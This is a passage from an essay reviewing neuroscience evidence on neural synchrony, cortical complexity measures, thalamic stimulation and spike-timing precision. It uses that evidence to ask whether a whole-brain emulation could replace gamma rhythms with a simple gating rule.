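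In all these studies, the drug and the loss of responsiveness occur together, so a change in synchrony might be an effect of either. To separate the two, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, anaesthetised rats with sevoflurane and then delivered carbachol, a drug that mimics the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, to the prefrontal cortex. The rats woke up while still breathing enough anaesthetic for surgery. Carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake them, and neither did noradrenaline in either place.

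Sevoflurane reduced connectivity between cortical areas at 85 to 155 Hz. That connectivity stayed low in the rats that woke and recovered only after the researchers turned off the gas, so its loss seems to be an effect of the drug. *Accelerated Recovery of Consciousness after General Anesthesia* adds that connectivity in the high-gamma band is lowest in rats during REM sleep, so if rats dream as people do, experience doesn't need it. Both findings concern higher frequencies than the 40 Hz theorists had in mind, so wakefulness may still require synchrony nearer 40 Hz.

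### Can a narrower kind of synchrony be sufficient?

Singer had already conceded that synchrony needs further specification to be the neural correlate of consciousness. A defender can add that the synchrony of sleep and seizures is the wrong kind, because it is too slow, lasts too long or involves too much of the brain. On this view, conscious synchrony would be fast and brief, and would link only some groups of neurons.

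Such conditions make the theory more precise only if its defenders state them exactly enough for an experiment to contradict them. A frequency condition can be that exact, and it excludes slow waves and absence seizures, but apparently not the excessive beta and gamma synchrony in some temporal-lobe seizures, so the theory needs another condition as well. Requiring synchrony to be brief and selective would exclude those seizures too, but no defender has specified a maximum duration or number of areas. Without such limits, anyone could call a state "excessively" synchronous after learning that the person was unconscious, and no recording could count against the theory.

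Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis is in a stronger position because it already required a large repertoire of states as well as integration in 1998, and too much synchrony shrinks that repertoire. According to Sarasso and colleagues' review, the hypothesis implies that complexity should fall in non-REM sleep, general anaesthesia and generalised seizures, but remain high in REM sleep, when the brain is largely cut off from the senses. These predictions could have turned out wrong, and researchers lacked the means to test them properly in 1998.

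### Stimulating the cortex and compressing the response

The best-known test of these predictions uses the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali introduced with Tononi, Marcello Massimini and other colleagues in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). A coil held against the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse that excites a patch of cortex. Electrodes record the response, which the researchers average over about 150 pulses. They estimate where in the cortex it arose, and fill in a table with a 1 wherever a place was significantly active at a given moment and a 0 everywhere else. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the table.

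$$\mathrm{PCI}=\frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is the entropy of a random table with the same share of 1s. A large random table scores about 1, and a very repetitive one scores close to 0.

Suppose the table covers four places at four moments, and six of its 16 entries are 1s. If activity spreads until every place is on, the entries might read 0000 0000 0011 1111, and a simple version of the algorithm needs three patterns. If the active places keep changing, as in 0001 1010 0100 0101, it needs six. L and H are the same in both cases, so the second table scores twice as high.

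The index can be low because the pulse affects only the tissue near the coil, a failure of integration, or because it sets off much the same response everywhere, a failure of differentiation. One volunteer showed both failures in non-REM sleep. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse of 90 volts per metre gave an index of 0.51. In non-REM sleep the same pulse produced a brief local response and an index of 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre then set off a slow wave that involved much of the cortex, but this extra synchronous activity raised the index only to 0.23.

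Most of the values in the table come from Casali and his colleagues. The ketamine values are from Sarasso and colleagues' volunteers.

| State | Responsiveness or report | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake (32 healthy people) | Responsive | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | Responded to a loud voice or mild prodding | 0.34–0.42 |
| REM sleep (one person) | Reported a dream on waking | 0.46 |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | Unresponsive, reported dreams afterwards | 0.35–0.55 |
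| Non-REM sleep | Unresponsive | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | Unresponsive | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | Unresponsive | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | Unresponsive | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (six patients) | Awake but no sign of awareness | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | Inconsistent signs of awareness | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (two patients) | Communicated by eye movements | 0.51–0.62 |

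The ketamine result is the most valuable because it shows that the index doesn't just measure responsiveness. The propofol and xenon results show that it doesn't just measure the extent of synchrony either. The response stayed near the coil under propofol and spread across the cortex as one large wave under xenon, yet the index was low in both. These findings depend on people remembering their experiences, but Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 people who received propofol or xenon dreamed and then forgot.

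The index is harder to interpret in patients who can't communicate. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first validated it on people who could report their experiences, then applied it to unresponsive patients. Some patients in a vegetative state scored high, and the researchers suggest they may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and four of 11 unresponsive ones in a new sample. The index alone can't show whether those four had experiences. If they did, it detected something that bedside examination had missed. If they didn't, high complexity isn't sufficient for consciousness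 either.

Pal's rats raise the same problem. In rats that stayed anaesthetised after receiving noradrenaline or parietal carbachol, complexity rose to about the same level as in the rats that woke. Pal and colleagues conclude that the level of consciousness doesn't always track complexity or connectivity. Some of the unresponsive rats may have been having experiences, as the volunteers on ketamine were, but rats can't report them afterwards.

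Pal and colleagues also measured the complexity of spontaneous activity, without a pulse. Sarasso and colleagues warn in their review that such measures may score a collection of independent sources as highly as a single integrated system. The index is less vulnerable to this because averaging removes activity that the pulse didn't cause. But *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) used a large-scale brain model to argue that shared network-level factors govern both kinds of complexity. If that holds for rats, Pal's result may count against the index too.

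The 2021 review found 182 studies of complexity and consciousness, and reported that every study comparing the presence and absence of consciousness supported complexity measures. But it excluded animal-only studies, so Pal's experiment could not have been included as a counterexample.

### What averaged recordings leave out

The index gives little information about precise timing. Small shifts in timing from pulse to pulse blur fast rhythms in the average response, just as shifts between trials can hide them from the Cogitate measure of phase consistency. Waking and unconscious responses also differ most between 50 and 150 ms (two to six gamma cycles) after the pulse. An emulation that simulated a firing rate for each small group of neurons, but no individual spikes, might therefore reach a waking score.

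An emulation with a high index might still not have the right experiences. The six volunteers averaged 0.48 on the index when awake and 0.44 while dreaming under ketamine, although they described dreams that had nothing to do with the room around them. Sarasso and colleagues' review treats consciousness as the capacity for any experience at all, and the index measures that capacity. It wouldn't show whether the colours and shapes in an emulation's experience had joined into objects.

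Comparisons of states could also easily miss the synchrony that might do the joining. Pal and colleagues calculated connectivity from two-second stretches of recording and averaged it over five minutes. The burst that Melloni and colleagues found when people saw a word was brief, and a burst of 100 ms would fill a twentieth of one stretch. Bursts linking different groups of neurons with different lags would partly cancel in the average. A waking rat could therefore have low measured connectivity even if a separate burst accompanied every object it saw. To find out whether the rat needs those bursts, an experimenter would have to disrupt them while it stayed awake.

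## Interventions and routing: does synchrony do work that a gate could not?

Researchers who disrupt synchrony to test whether it matters need a specific hypothesis about what it might do. The most influential one comes from Pascal Fries, who had worked with Singer on the squinting cats. In 2005 he proposed that groups of neurons communicate best when their rhythms are aligned, which he called communication through coherence. Coherence measures phase consistency, giving more weight to moments when the signals are strong.

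### How a rhythm could select a signal

Like Singer, Fries holds that a sender's spikes have the most effect if they arrive in the few milliseconds of each gamma cycle before inhibition sets in. *Rhythms For Cognition* (Fries, 2015) applies this to a group of neurons that receives input from several senders at once, each representing a different object. The sender representing the attended object has a stronger and faster gamma rhythm, so it pulls the receiver's rhythm into step with its own. Its spikes then keep arriving when the receiver is excitable, while the other senders' spikes tend to arrive when it is inhibited.

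A simple formula captures the idea. If φ is the phase at which a spike arrives, measured from the receiver's most excitable moment, its effect might be

$$G(\varphi)=G_0\,(1+m\cos\varphi)$$

where G₀ is the average effect and m is the strength of the modulation. With m = 0.6, a spike that arrives at the best phase has an effect of 1.6 G₀, and one that arrives half a cycle later has an effect of 0.4 G₀. In-phase input is four times as effective.

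A sender's spikes don't all arrive at one phase, though. If they are spread symmetrically around φ with vector strength R, their average effect is G₀(1 + mR cos φ). The advantage of being in phase therefore depends on how tightly the sender's spikes follow its rhythm. The table gives this advantage for a 40 Hz rhythm.

| Timing of the sender's spikes | Vector strength | In-phase effect ÷ anti-phase effect |
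|---|---|---|
| All at the same phase | 1 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of 2 ms | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation of 5 ms | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation of 10 ms | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Random, with a rate that swings by 20 per cent | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The last row describes the 10,000 loosely synchronised neurons in the earlier example. An electrode would easily pick up their rhythm, but aligning it with a receiver would make their spikes only 13 per cent more effective than putting the two in anti-phase. A strong rhythm in the field potential therefore doesn't show that the brain has a useful way of selecting signals.

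Communication through coherence requires timing to within about 5 ms, but only at the population level, because it doesn't matter which of the sender's neurons fire in a given cycle. An emulation that averages firing rates over 5 ms keeps about 94 per cent of the amplitude of a 40 Hz rhythm and could reproduce the mechanism directly. One that averages over 25 ms loses the rhythm entirely and would need another way to select signals.

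### Does coherence cause communication or result from it?

Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) argue in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication* that communication between areas causes coherence, rather than the other way round. When neurons in one area spike, they produce synaptic currents in other areas as well as their own. If the spikes are rhythmic, the same rhythm appears in the field potentials of both the sending and receiving areas, making them coherent even if the receiving area has no rhythm of its own.

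Suppose that the receiver's field is the sum of the sender's signal, multiplied by a connection strength w, and unrelated local activity. At any frequency, the squared coherence is

$$C^2=\frac{w^2S}{w^2S+N}$$

where S is the power of the sender's signal and N is the power of the local activity. If w is 0.3 and S equals N, squared coherence is 0.08. If the sender's gamma power then rises tenfold, it becomes 0.47. The connection is exactly as strong as before and the receiver has no excitable phase, but an experimenter would see coherence rise almost sixfold.

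Much of the evidence for Fries's hypothesis comes from studies in which coherence between areas rises with attention. Attention also shifts the peak frequency of the gamma rhythm in V1. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, used a computer model to argue that such shifts can explain the rise in coherence.

In *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023) describe four ways in which brain areas might coordinate their timing. The first two are Fries's mechanism and the plain transmission that Schneider and colleagues describe. The third is non-linear integration. The fourth is communication through resonance, in which a sender has more influence when its rhythm moves towards the frequency that the receiver responds to most strongly. They also list difficulties for Fries's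 hypothesis, some about which cell types in which cortical layers lock their spikes to the rhythm, and others about how much rhythms vary between networks and brain states.

If plain transmission explains the coherence, a coarse emulation could drop the rhythm without losing any means of selecting signals. If resonance explains it, the emulation would lose one, because a model that averages over 25 ms can't represent the gamma frequencies to which a receiver would respond. Fast rhythms might therefore still be needed even if Fries's hypothesis is wrong.

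Defenders of the hypothesis cite behavioural evidence. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* links synchrony between areas to better performance, and cites evidence that gamma influences run mainly from lower visual areas to higher ones and beta influences mainly the other way. But stronger transmission could improve performance and raise coherence at the same time, so the link doesn't show that synchrony causes the improvement. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* acknowledges that definitive causal evidence is still lacking.

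Some theorists think synchrony and gating need not be alternatives. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes a model in which neurons scale down one another's responses. This scaling produces a resonance, which creates peaks in coherence between areas. The scaling also suppresses weakly driven neurons, so the areas communicate through fewer patterns of activity at the frequencies of those peaks. In this model, one mechanism produces both coherence and selective communication, and neither causes the other.

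Fries's account also needs a rhythm steady enough for a receiver to follow. According to *Distributed and dynamical communication*, gamma looks regular and sustained only when researchers average over many trials, but a receiver has to work with single trials. If the rhythm comes in short bursts, the receiver may have only a few cycles to align with it.

### Changing the timing without adding spikes

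Stimulation usually changes both when neurons fire and how much they fire. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter must change when they fire while holding the amount of firing constant.

An experiment that Fries described in a talk listed by the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2017) comes close. His group used constant light to activate neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. The light supplied no rhythm, but the cortex responded with a gamma rhythm of its own. This rhythm was enough to make the strength of the neurons' responses to input vary with its phase, much as in awake monkeys with a natural gamma rhythm. Because the light adds excitation continuously, it can't by itself produce a difference between phases.

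This is good evidence that the phase of a rhythm can change the effect of an input, as the formula for G(φ) assumes. It doesn't show that the brain uses phase to choose between signals. It also doesn't support a link with consciousness, since the rhythm had this effect in anaesthetised cats.

*Causal modulation of right hemisphere fronto-parietal phase synchrony with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* bears more directly on perception. Researchers gave healthy volunteers a short burst of magnetic pulses over the right frontal eye field, an area involved in directing attention, just before a faint target appeared. Regular bursts at 30 Hz increased synchrony between frontal and parietal sites and made people more sensitive to targets on the left. Irregular bursts with the same number of pulses did neither.

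This is one of the better designs because the irregular bursts control for the amount of stimulation. Regular bursts may still cause more firing than irregular ones in a network that resonates at 30 Hz. The result also concerns attention as much as awareness, since people who attend to the left side of a screen will detect more there even if synchrony has no part in the experience itself.

A related experiment also stimulated the frontal eye field to imitate an attentional signal, and varied the visual input. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations* concludes that phase-amplitude coupling, in which the strength of a fast rhythm follows the phase of a slower one, is a causal mechanism of attention. It accepts that coherence may result from communication, but notes that Vinck's framework still allows phase shifts to select signals over short periods.

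### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

The most dramatic interventions target the central thalamus. *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from 845 neurons in two macaques during wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia with isoflurane or propofol. The neurons were in a frontal area, a parietal area and the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus, which connects to both areas and resembles the nonspecific nuclei in Llinás's theory. Under anaesthesia, firing slowed in this nucleus and in the deep layers of the cortex, and coherence between areas fell at all frequencies above 4 Hz.

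They then passed current through 16 contacts in the thalamus while the anaesthetic continued. When stimulation succeeded, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached with their forelimbs and reacted to a pinch. These behaviours ended soon after the current stopped. At the sites where stimulation worked, 50 Hz reliably raised arousal, whereas 2, 10 and 200 Hz did not. Even at 50 Hz, only 55 of 226 stimulations reached the researchers' threshold for success. Stimulation was more likely to succeed when the contacts were closer to the centre of the nucleus.

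Some neurons in this nucleus fire about 40 to 50 times a second when a monkey is awake, and Redinbaugh and colleagues suggest that 50 Hz stimulation may work partly because it mimics that firing rate. The effect of frequency therefore may not support Llinás's view that the cortex needs a gamma rhythm from the thalamus. A rate-coded emulation could supply the same firing rate without a rhythm.

The cortical recordings don't separate the two explanations either. Successful stimulation increased coherence within and between the cortical areas, but it also increased firing in the deep layers of the parietal area. Power and coherence didn't change together, which counts against the idea that coherence rose only because the rhythms became stronger. However, the nucleus sends fibres to both areas, so a shared input could have made them coherent. A shared input explains coherence near 50 Hz better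 than the coherence that returned at 8 to 15 Hz, which the pulses didn't supply directly.

Other experiments make 50 Hz look less special. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* reports rousing monkeys with pulses at 180 Hz, close to the 200 Hz that had failed in Redinbaugh's experiment. The two studies used different electrodes and stimulated somewhat different parts of the thalamus. *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus* reports that stimulation woke four of seven sleeping rats at 40 Hz and four of six at 100 Hz. At 10 Hz, four of seven rats froze as if in an absence seizure and then went back to sleep. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes a similar effect in an awake primate, where stimulating the central lateral nucleus at some frequencies disturbed consciousness.

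These results suggest that the central thalamus must receive frequent enough input, which could be a requirement on firing rate. Low-frequency stimulation may impair consciousness by forcing the cortex into a slow, seizure-like rhythm, but it also delivers fewer pulses, so comparing frequencies can't show whether the rhythm or the number of pulses matters. A better test would compare a regular train at 50 Hz with an irregular train averaging 50 pulses a second. Another would deliver the same regular pulses either to all 16 contacts at once, as Redinbaugh and colleagues did, or to each contact at a different moment. If only the simultaneous pulses woke the monkeys, the cause would be synchrony among thalamic neurons rather than their firing rate.

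Even that result would leave some doubt about how stimulation affects neurons. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* notes that the mechanisms of deep brain stimulation remain unclear, and that it may excite neurons, inhibit them, make their activity more regular or alter communication between them.

Opening the eyes also isn't proof of experience. In a study led by Jordy Tasserie, stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques roused them and restored their brains' responses to unexpected changes in a series of sounds. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review, reports that the stimulation also restored a more varied set of spontaneous activity patterns, as Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis would predict for a waking brain. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus didn't rouse the monkeys,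 but *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the researchers didn't run the sound test during that control stimulation.

### The thalamus while people see

In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of patients with implanted electrodes during a visual task. Activity related to conscious perception began earlier and was stronger in the intralaminar nuclei (which include the central lateral nucleus) and the medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. When patients saw the image, the thalamus and prefrontal cortex briefly synchronized, and the phase of a theta rhythm in the intralaminar and medial nuclei drove this synchrony.

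Stockart and colleagues note that the study had five patients, and that the activity may partly reflect preparation of the report, because the patients looked at faint striped patterns and reported what they saw. They also describe a separate study of seven patients in which the thalamus responded to seen faces, but not unseen ones, from about 250 ms after the face appeared.

Fang and colleagues call the thalamus a gate, but they recorded activity and didn't alter it. When they say the thalamus "drove" the prefrontal cortex, they mean that the phase of one signal predicts what happens in the other. A third area could produce the same relation by sending signals to both and reaching the thalamus first. If the thalamus does drive the prefrontal cortex, it does so in theta cycles of about 140 to 250 ms, which an emulation that averaged firing rates over 25 ms could easily represent.

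Researchers can now test the thalamus in healthy people without surgery. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) describes applying focused ultrasound to different parts of the thalamus while volunteers tried to detect faint images. The analysis improves on simple reports by separating how well people detect an image from how willing they are to report one. But ultrasound alters the activity of a region as a whole, so this method is better suited to showing which parts of the thalamus perception depends on than whether it depends on precise timing.

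### Replacing the rhythm with a gate

An emulation that averages firing rates over 25 ms or more has no gamma phases. If communication through coherence is right, the emulation's builders would need another way to favour the attended signal. They could multiply each input by a gate, set to 1.6 for the attended object and 0.4 for its rival. If each object sent 20 units of input, the receiver would get 32 units from the attended object and 8 from its rival, the same amounts that perfectly timed spikes would deliver on average under the formula. The gate could also switch as quickly as the emulation's time step allowed.

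The builders would still need a rule for setting the gate. In Fries's account, the sender with the stronger and faster rhythm captures the receiver, so no separate controller has to choose between senders. The rule would have to replace this process, perhaps with a calculation based on how bright each object is and how much the person is attending to it. A rule that works for ordinary scenes might select the wrong signal in an unfamiliar one.

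A good gate would also filter signals better than a brain can. Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, modelled a receiver picking one signal out of several, which it could do only if the target differed from the distractors in the amplitude, phase or frequency of its rhythm. Accuracy fell sharply when distractors oscillated in the same frequency band with no fixed phase relation to the target, because their overlap with the receiver's excitable phase kept changing.

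The formula for G(φ) can be used to estimate how often this could happen. Suppose the target always arrives at the best phase and each distractor arrives at a random one. A distractor gets at least 90 per cent of the target's gain if its phase is within about 43 degrees of the best one, a range that covers nearly a quarter of all phases. With five independent distractors, the chance that at least one is in this range at any moment is about 74 per cent. A difference in frequency takes time to help. A distractor at 50 Hz drifts through every phase of a 40 Hz receiver once in 100 ms, so its gain averages G₀ over that time but could be close to 1.6 G₀ over a single cycle.

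An emulated person with a perfect gate would therefore be less distractible than the original. The emulation's builders could make the gate leak at random, in the proportions the formula predicts, but they would need to know how the real rhythms behave to get those proportions right.

Synchrony also limits how strongly two areas can signal to each other. Suppose areas A and B both oscillate at 40 Hz, signals take 5 ms to travel between them, and B's rhythm runs 5 ms behind A's. Spikes from A then reach B at B's best phase and have a gain of 1.6. Spikes from B reach A 10 ms after A's best phase, where the gain is only 0.51. Separate gates could set the gain to 1.6 in both directions, giving the emulation stronger reentry than the two areas could have at 40 Hz.

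The most lasting difference may come from learning. In a common simplified rule, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after, and the effect decays over about 20 ms. Imagine a receiving neuron that fires 40 times a second, always at its most excitable phase. One input arrives 5 ms before each firing and another arrives 5 ms after. Both have the same gain, 1.19, so one gate setting is right for both. But the earlier input also arrives 20 ms after the previous firing, and its net change per cycle, in units of the largest possible change, is

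$$e^{-5/20}-e^{-20/20}\approx 0.41$$

For the later input, the net change is −0.41. The first synapse keeps strengthening and the second keeps weakening, although they have the same firing rate and the same immediate effect. An emulation with a gate might behave correctly at first and then gradually learn the wrong things. Adding a phase to the learning rule would fix this, but the emulation would then simulate much of the rhythm the gate was meant to replace.

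Synchrony may also have functions other than selecting signals. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* lists several proposals in which the phase of a spike carries information, for instance by separating items held in working memory or labelling places in the visual field. It also raises the possibility that oscillations are an unavoidable by-product with no function. A gate that copies only the selection of signals would leave out any phase code the brain uses.

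### Which theories would accept the gate

Fries's hypothesis is about communication, so a gate that delivered the same signals would satisfy it. A gate would probably also be compatible with Crick and Koch's 2003 theory, in which synchrony only helps a coalition of neurons to win. In their 1990 theory, synchrony also marks which features belong to one object, so the emulation would need a gate for each feature at each location, and a rule for opening the right ones together.

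Llinás's theory requires input from two sets of thalamic loops to reach the cortex at the same time. A modeller could replace the coincidence with a unit that responds only when both inputs are active. Whether this would satisfy the theory depends on whether the coincidence produces the experience or is part of it, and Llinás's account of "binding" allows either reading.

Under Edelman and Tononi's 1998 hypothesis, the method of routing wouldn't matter as long as groups of neurons remained integrated and had enough possible states. But a gate might not meet these conditions in practice. The review that describes Tasserie's work also reports a model of cortical pyramidal neurons in which integrated information, the quantity in Tononi's later theory, was highest when thalamic input produced synchronous bursts that varied over time. A gate applied to average rates would not produce such bursts.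 Under the later theory, though, whether an emulation was conscious would depend on the computer's own circuits, so the choice between a simulated rhythm and a simulated gate would matter much less.

The strongest objection to replacing synchrony with a gate comes from theories that treat synchrony as part of the experience. Ward locates experience in synchronised activity in the dendrites of the thalamus, and a gate removes that activity. Engel and Singer suggest that synchrony may be necessary for awareness, so they could say that the emulation reproduces the effects of synchrony but lacks the synchrony that awareness requires.

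Under the Nested Observer Windows model, a gate could replace only part of what synchrony does. The model describes the brain as a hierarchy of "observer windows", each integrating its own information through synchrony with no time lag. *Hierarchical consciousness* describes coherence between windows as a kind of dialogue, in which a consistent lag helps signals arrive when the receiving neurons are ready for them. A gate could do this job between windows, but it could not replace the synchrony inside each window, which on this theory makes the window a single observer.

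## Recordings of spike precision: how exact is the brain itself?

If an emulation has to preserve fine timing, its builders need to know how precise the brain's own timing is. A living neuron that receives the same input twice doesn't fire at exactly the same moments, a variation called spike jitter. Any theory that counts ordinary people as conscious must therefore allow for at least this much jitter.

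### One neuron, the same input, many times

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex with drugs and injected the same current into a neuron's cell body 20 to 25 times. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed between repetitions, but their timing did. The standard deviation of spike time was 0.62 ms for the first spike and 31 ms for the last, because each interval between spikes varied a little and the errors added up. One of their cells fired 14 times a second, which gives about 12 intervals in 0.9 seconds, so independent errors of 9 ms per interval would produce the 31 ms.

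They then added rapid random fluctuations to the current, imitating the mixture of excitation and inhibition that a cortical neuron receives in a living brain, and repeated the same waveform. This time the spikes came at nearly the same times in each repetition, throughout the stimulus. In the most reliable recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below 1 ms. Spike timing was less precise when the fluctuations were slower, but most responses stayed within 1 to 2 ms.

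The fluctuations help because a sudden rise in current sets the moment when the neuron fires, so timing errors from earlier spikes don't carry over. Large fluctuations also briefly lower the cell's voltage, which, according to *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons*, reduces the noise from ion channels opening and closing at random. A gamma rhythm, with its wave of inhibition in every cycle, probably keeps spikes on time.

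However, spikes sometimes appeared, disappeared or jumped by tens of milliseconds, and one such change could disturb several later spikes. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* reports that spike times are stable over a wide range of input strengths, but at certain strengths a small change in the stimulus shifts them a lot. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* found that reliability also varies by cell type and was highest in inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, many of which are fast-spiking. An emulation that gave every neuron the same jitter would therefore get the timing wrong in some of the cells most likely to follow a gamma rhythm.

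### Unreliable synapses

Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the synapses, which left out what is probably the largest source of noise. A spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50 per cent in brain slices for synapses between one type of large pyramidal cell, and an estimate of about 10 per cent for the same synapses in the living brain.

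Neurons can overcome this only by firing together. The rises in current that triggered spikes in the slices were about as large as ten small synaptic currents arriving within 10 ms. At a release probability of 10 per cent, 100 synapses must each receive a spike at the same time to deliver ten currents on average. The number delivered would still have a standard deviation of three, so about one such group of spikes in 35 would deliver fewer than four currents or more than 16. An emulation with perfectly reliable synapses would lack this variation and might be more synchronous than the brain it copied.

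Nolte and colleagues compared the sources of noise in a simulated piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Synaptic release failure alone made the activity vary almost as quickly as all the sources together, while ion-channel noise alone had a much slower effect. They estimate that any source missing from the model would have to move a neuron's voltage by about 1 millivolt to matter. But they included channel noise in only 1,137 irregularly firing cells, and they acknowledge that channel noise in long axons could add up to several milliseconds of jitter. That omission matters most for synchrony between distant areas, where signals travel furthest.

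Despite this noise, spikes in the living cortex can be precise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes fell within periods of a few milliseconds after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch, for example, must fire on some touches and not on others, because it can't fire a fraction of a spike. The variance is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whereas completely random firing would give 0.3.

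Measurements like these compare spikes with the stimulus, but synchrony depends on when neurons spike relative to one another. If two neurons both fire 10 ms late on one trial and 10 ms early on the next, each has a lot of jitter, but their spikes still coincide. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* studied such shared variability in the part of the cortex that handles touch. It notes that precise patterns can recur from trial to trial, but much of the variability remains unexplained. Jitter measured against a stimulus may therefore overstate the jitter that affects synchrony.

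### How jitter weakens phase locking

Suppose that a neuron would fire at the same phase of a rhythm of frequency f on every cycle, but that jitter moves each spike by a random time δ. The shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the calculation of vector strength, a shift of δ turns the spike's arrow through an angle of 2πfδ. Shifts in both directions are equally likely, so the sideways parts of the arrows cancel, and the length of the average arrow is the average of cos(2πfδ). Writing s for 2πfσ and expanding the cosine as a series gives

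$$R = 1-\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac{s^4}{8}-\dots = e^{-s^2/2}=e^{-(2\pi f\sigma)^2/2}$$

This formula gives the vector strengths used earlier to compare in-phase and anti-phase signals. The table also shows how jitter affects two neurons that should fire together. If their jitter is independent, the gap between their spikes has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Von der Malsburg's theory allows a gap of about 3 ms.

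| Jitter of each neuron (standard deviation) | Vector strength at 40 Hz | Paired spikes still within 3 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.97 | 97% |
| 3 ms | 0.75 | 52% |
| 5 ms | 0.45 | 33% |
| 10 ms | 0.04 | 17% |

Jitter of 3 ms preserves three quarters of the phase locking but removes almost half of the close coincidences. The spike-level requirement is therefore harder to meet than one for a gamma rhythm, even though both concern the same spikes.

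Rearranging the formula gives the largest jitter that leaves a chosen vector strength:

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{-2\ln R}}{2\pi f}$$

| Rhythm | Jitter that leaves 0.9 | Jitter that leaves 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Hz (upper gamma) | 0.9 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 40 Hz (gamma) | 1.8 ms | 4.7 ms |
| 20 Hz (beta) | 3.7 ms | 9.4 ms |
| 10 Hz | 7.3 ms | 19 ms |
| 6 Hz (theta) | 12 ms | 31 ms |
| 1 Hz (slow waves) | 73 ms | 187 ms |

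An emulation that must preserve 40 Hz phase locking almost completely can tolerate about 2 ms of jitter. For the 10 Hz intervals that Edelman and his colleagues suggested for the dynamic core, the limit is about 7 ms. Real jitter doesn't exactly follow a normal distribution, and the jumps in spike timing that Mainen and Sejnowski saw would weaken the locking further. If a tenth of the spikes landed at random phases, the vector strength would fall by another tenth.

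These limits apply to the brain's jitter and the emulation's errors combined. If the two are independent, their variances add and their vector strengths multiply. A neuron with 3 ms of jitter has a vector strength of 0.75 at 40 Hz, and an emulation that added errors of 2 ms would reduce it to 0.66. But an emulation has to generate its own noise anyway, so its builders could reduce that noise from 3 ms to 2.2 ms to bring the total back to 3 ms. This works only if the errors are random and smaller than the brain's own jitter, which isn't always true of simulators' errors. The same allowance would apply to an artificial unit that replaced a single living neuron.

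### One extra spike

A late or missing spike also changes the input to the many neurons its cell contacts. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated how many more spikes one extra spike causes. They injected small currents shaped like synaptic input into neurons in the whisker area of the cortex in anaesthetised rats, and measured how much each current raised the chance of a spike. A typical input raised it by 0.019. Each neuron contacts about 1,500 others, so one extra spike should cause about 28 ± 13 more.

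Unchecked, this growth would produce 28⁵, or about 17 million, extra spikes after five steps. In practice, extra excitatory and inhibitory spikes partly cancel, and the network soon loses spikes as often as it gains them. To test the estimate, London and colleagues triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded from its neighbours. The neighbours' firing rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second per neuron in the first 10 to 20 ms, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08.

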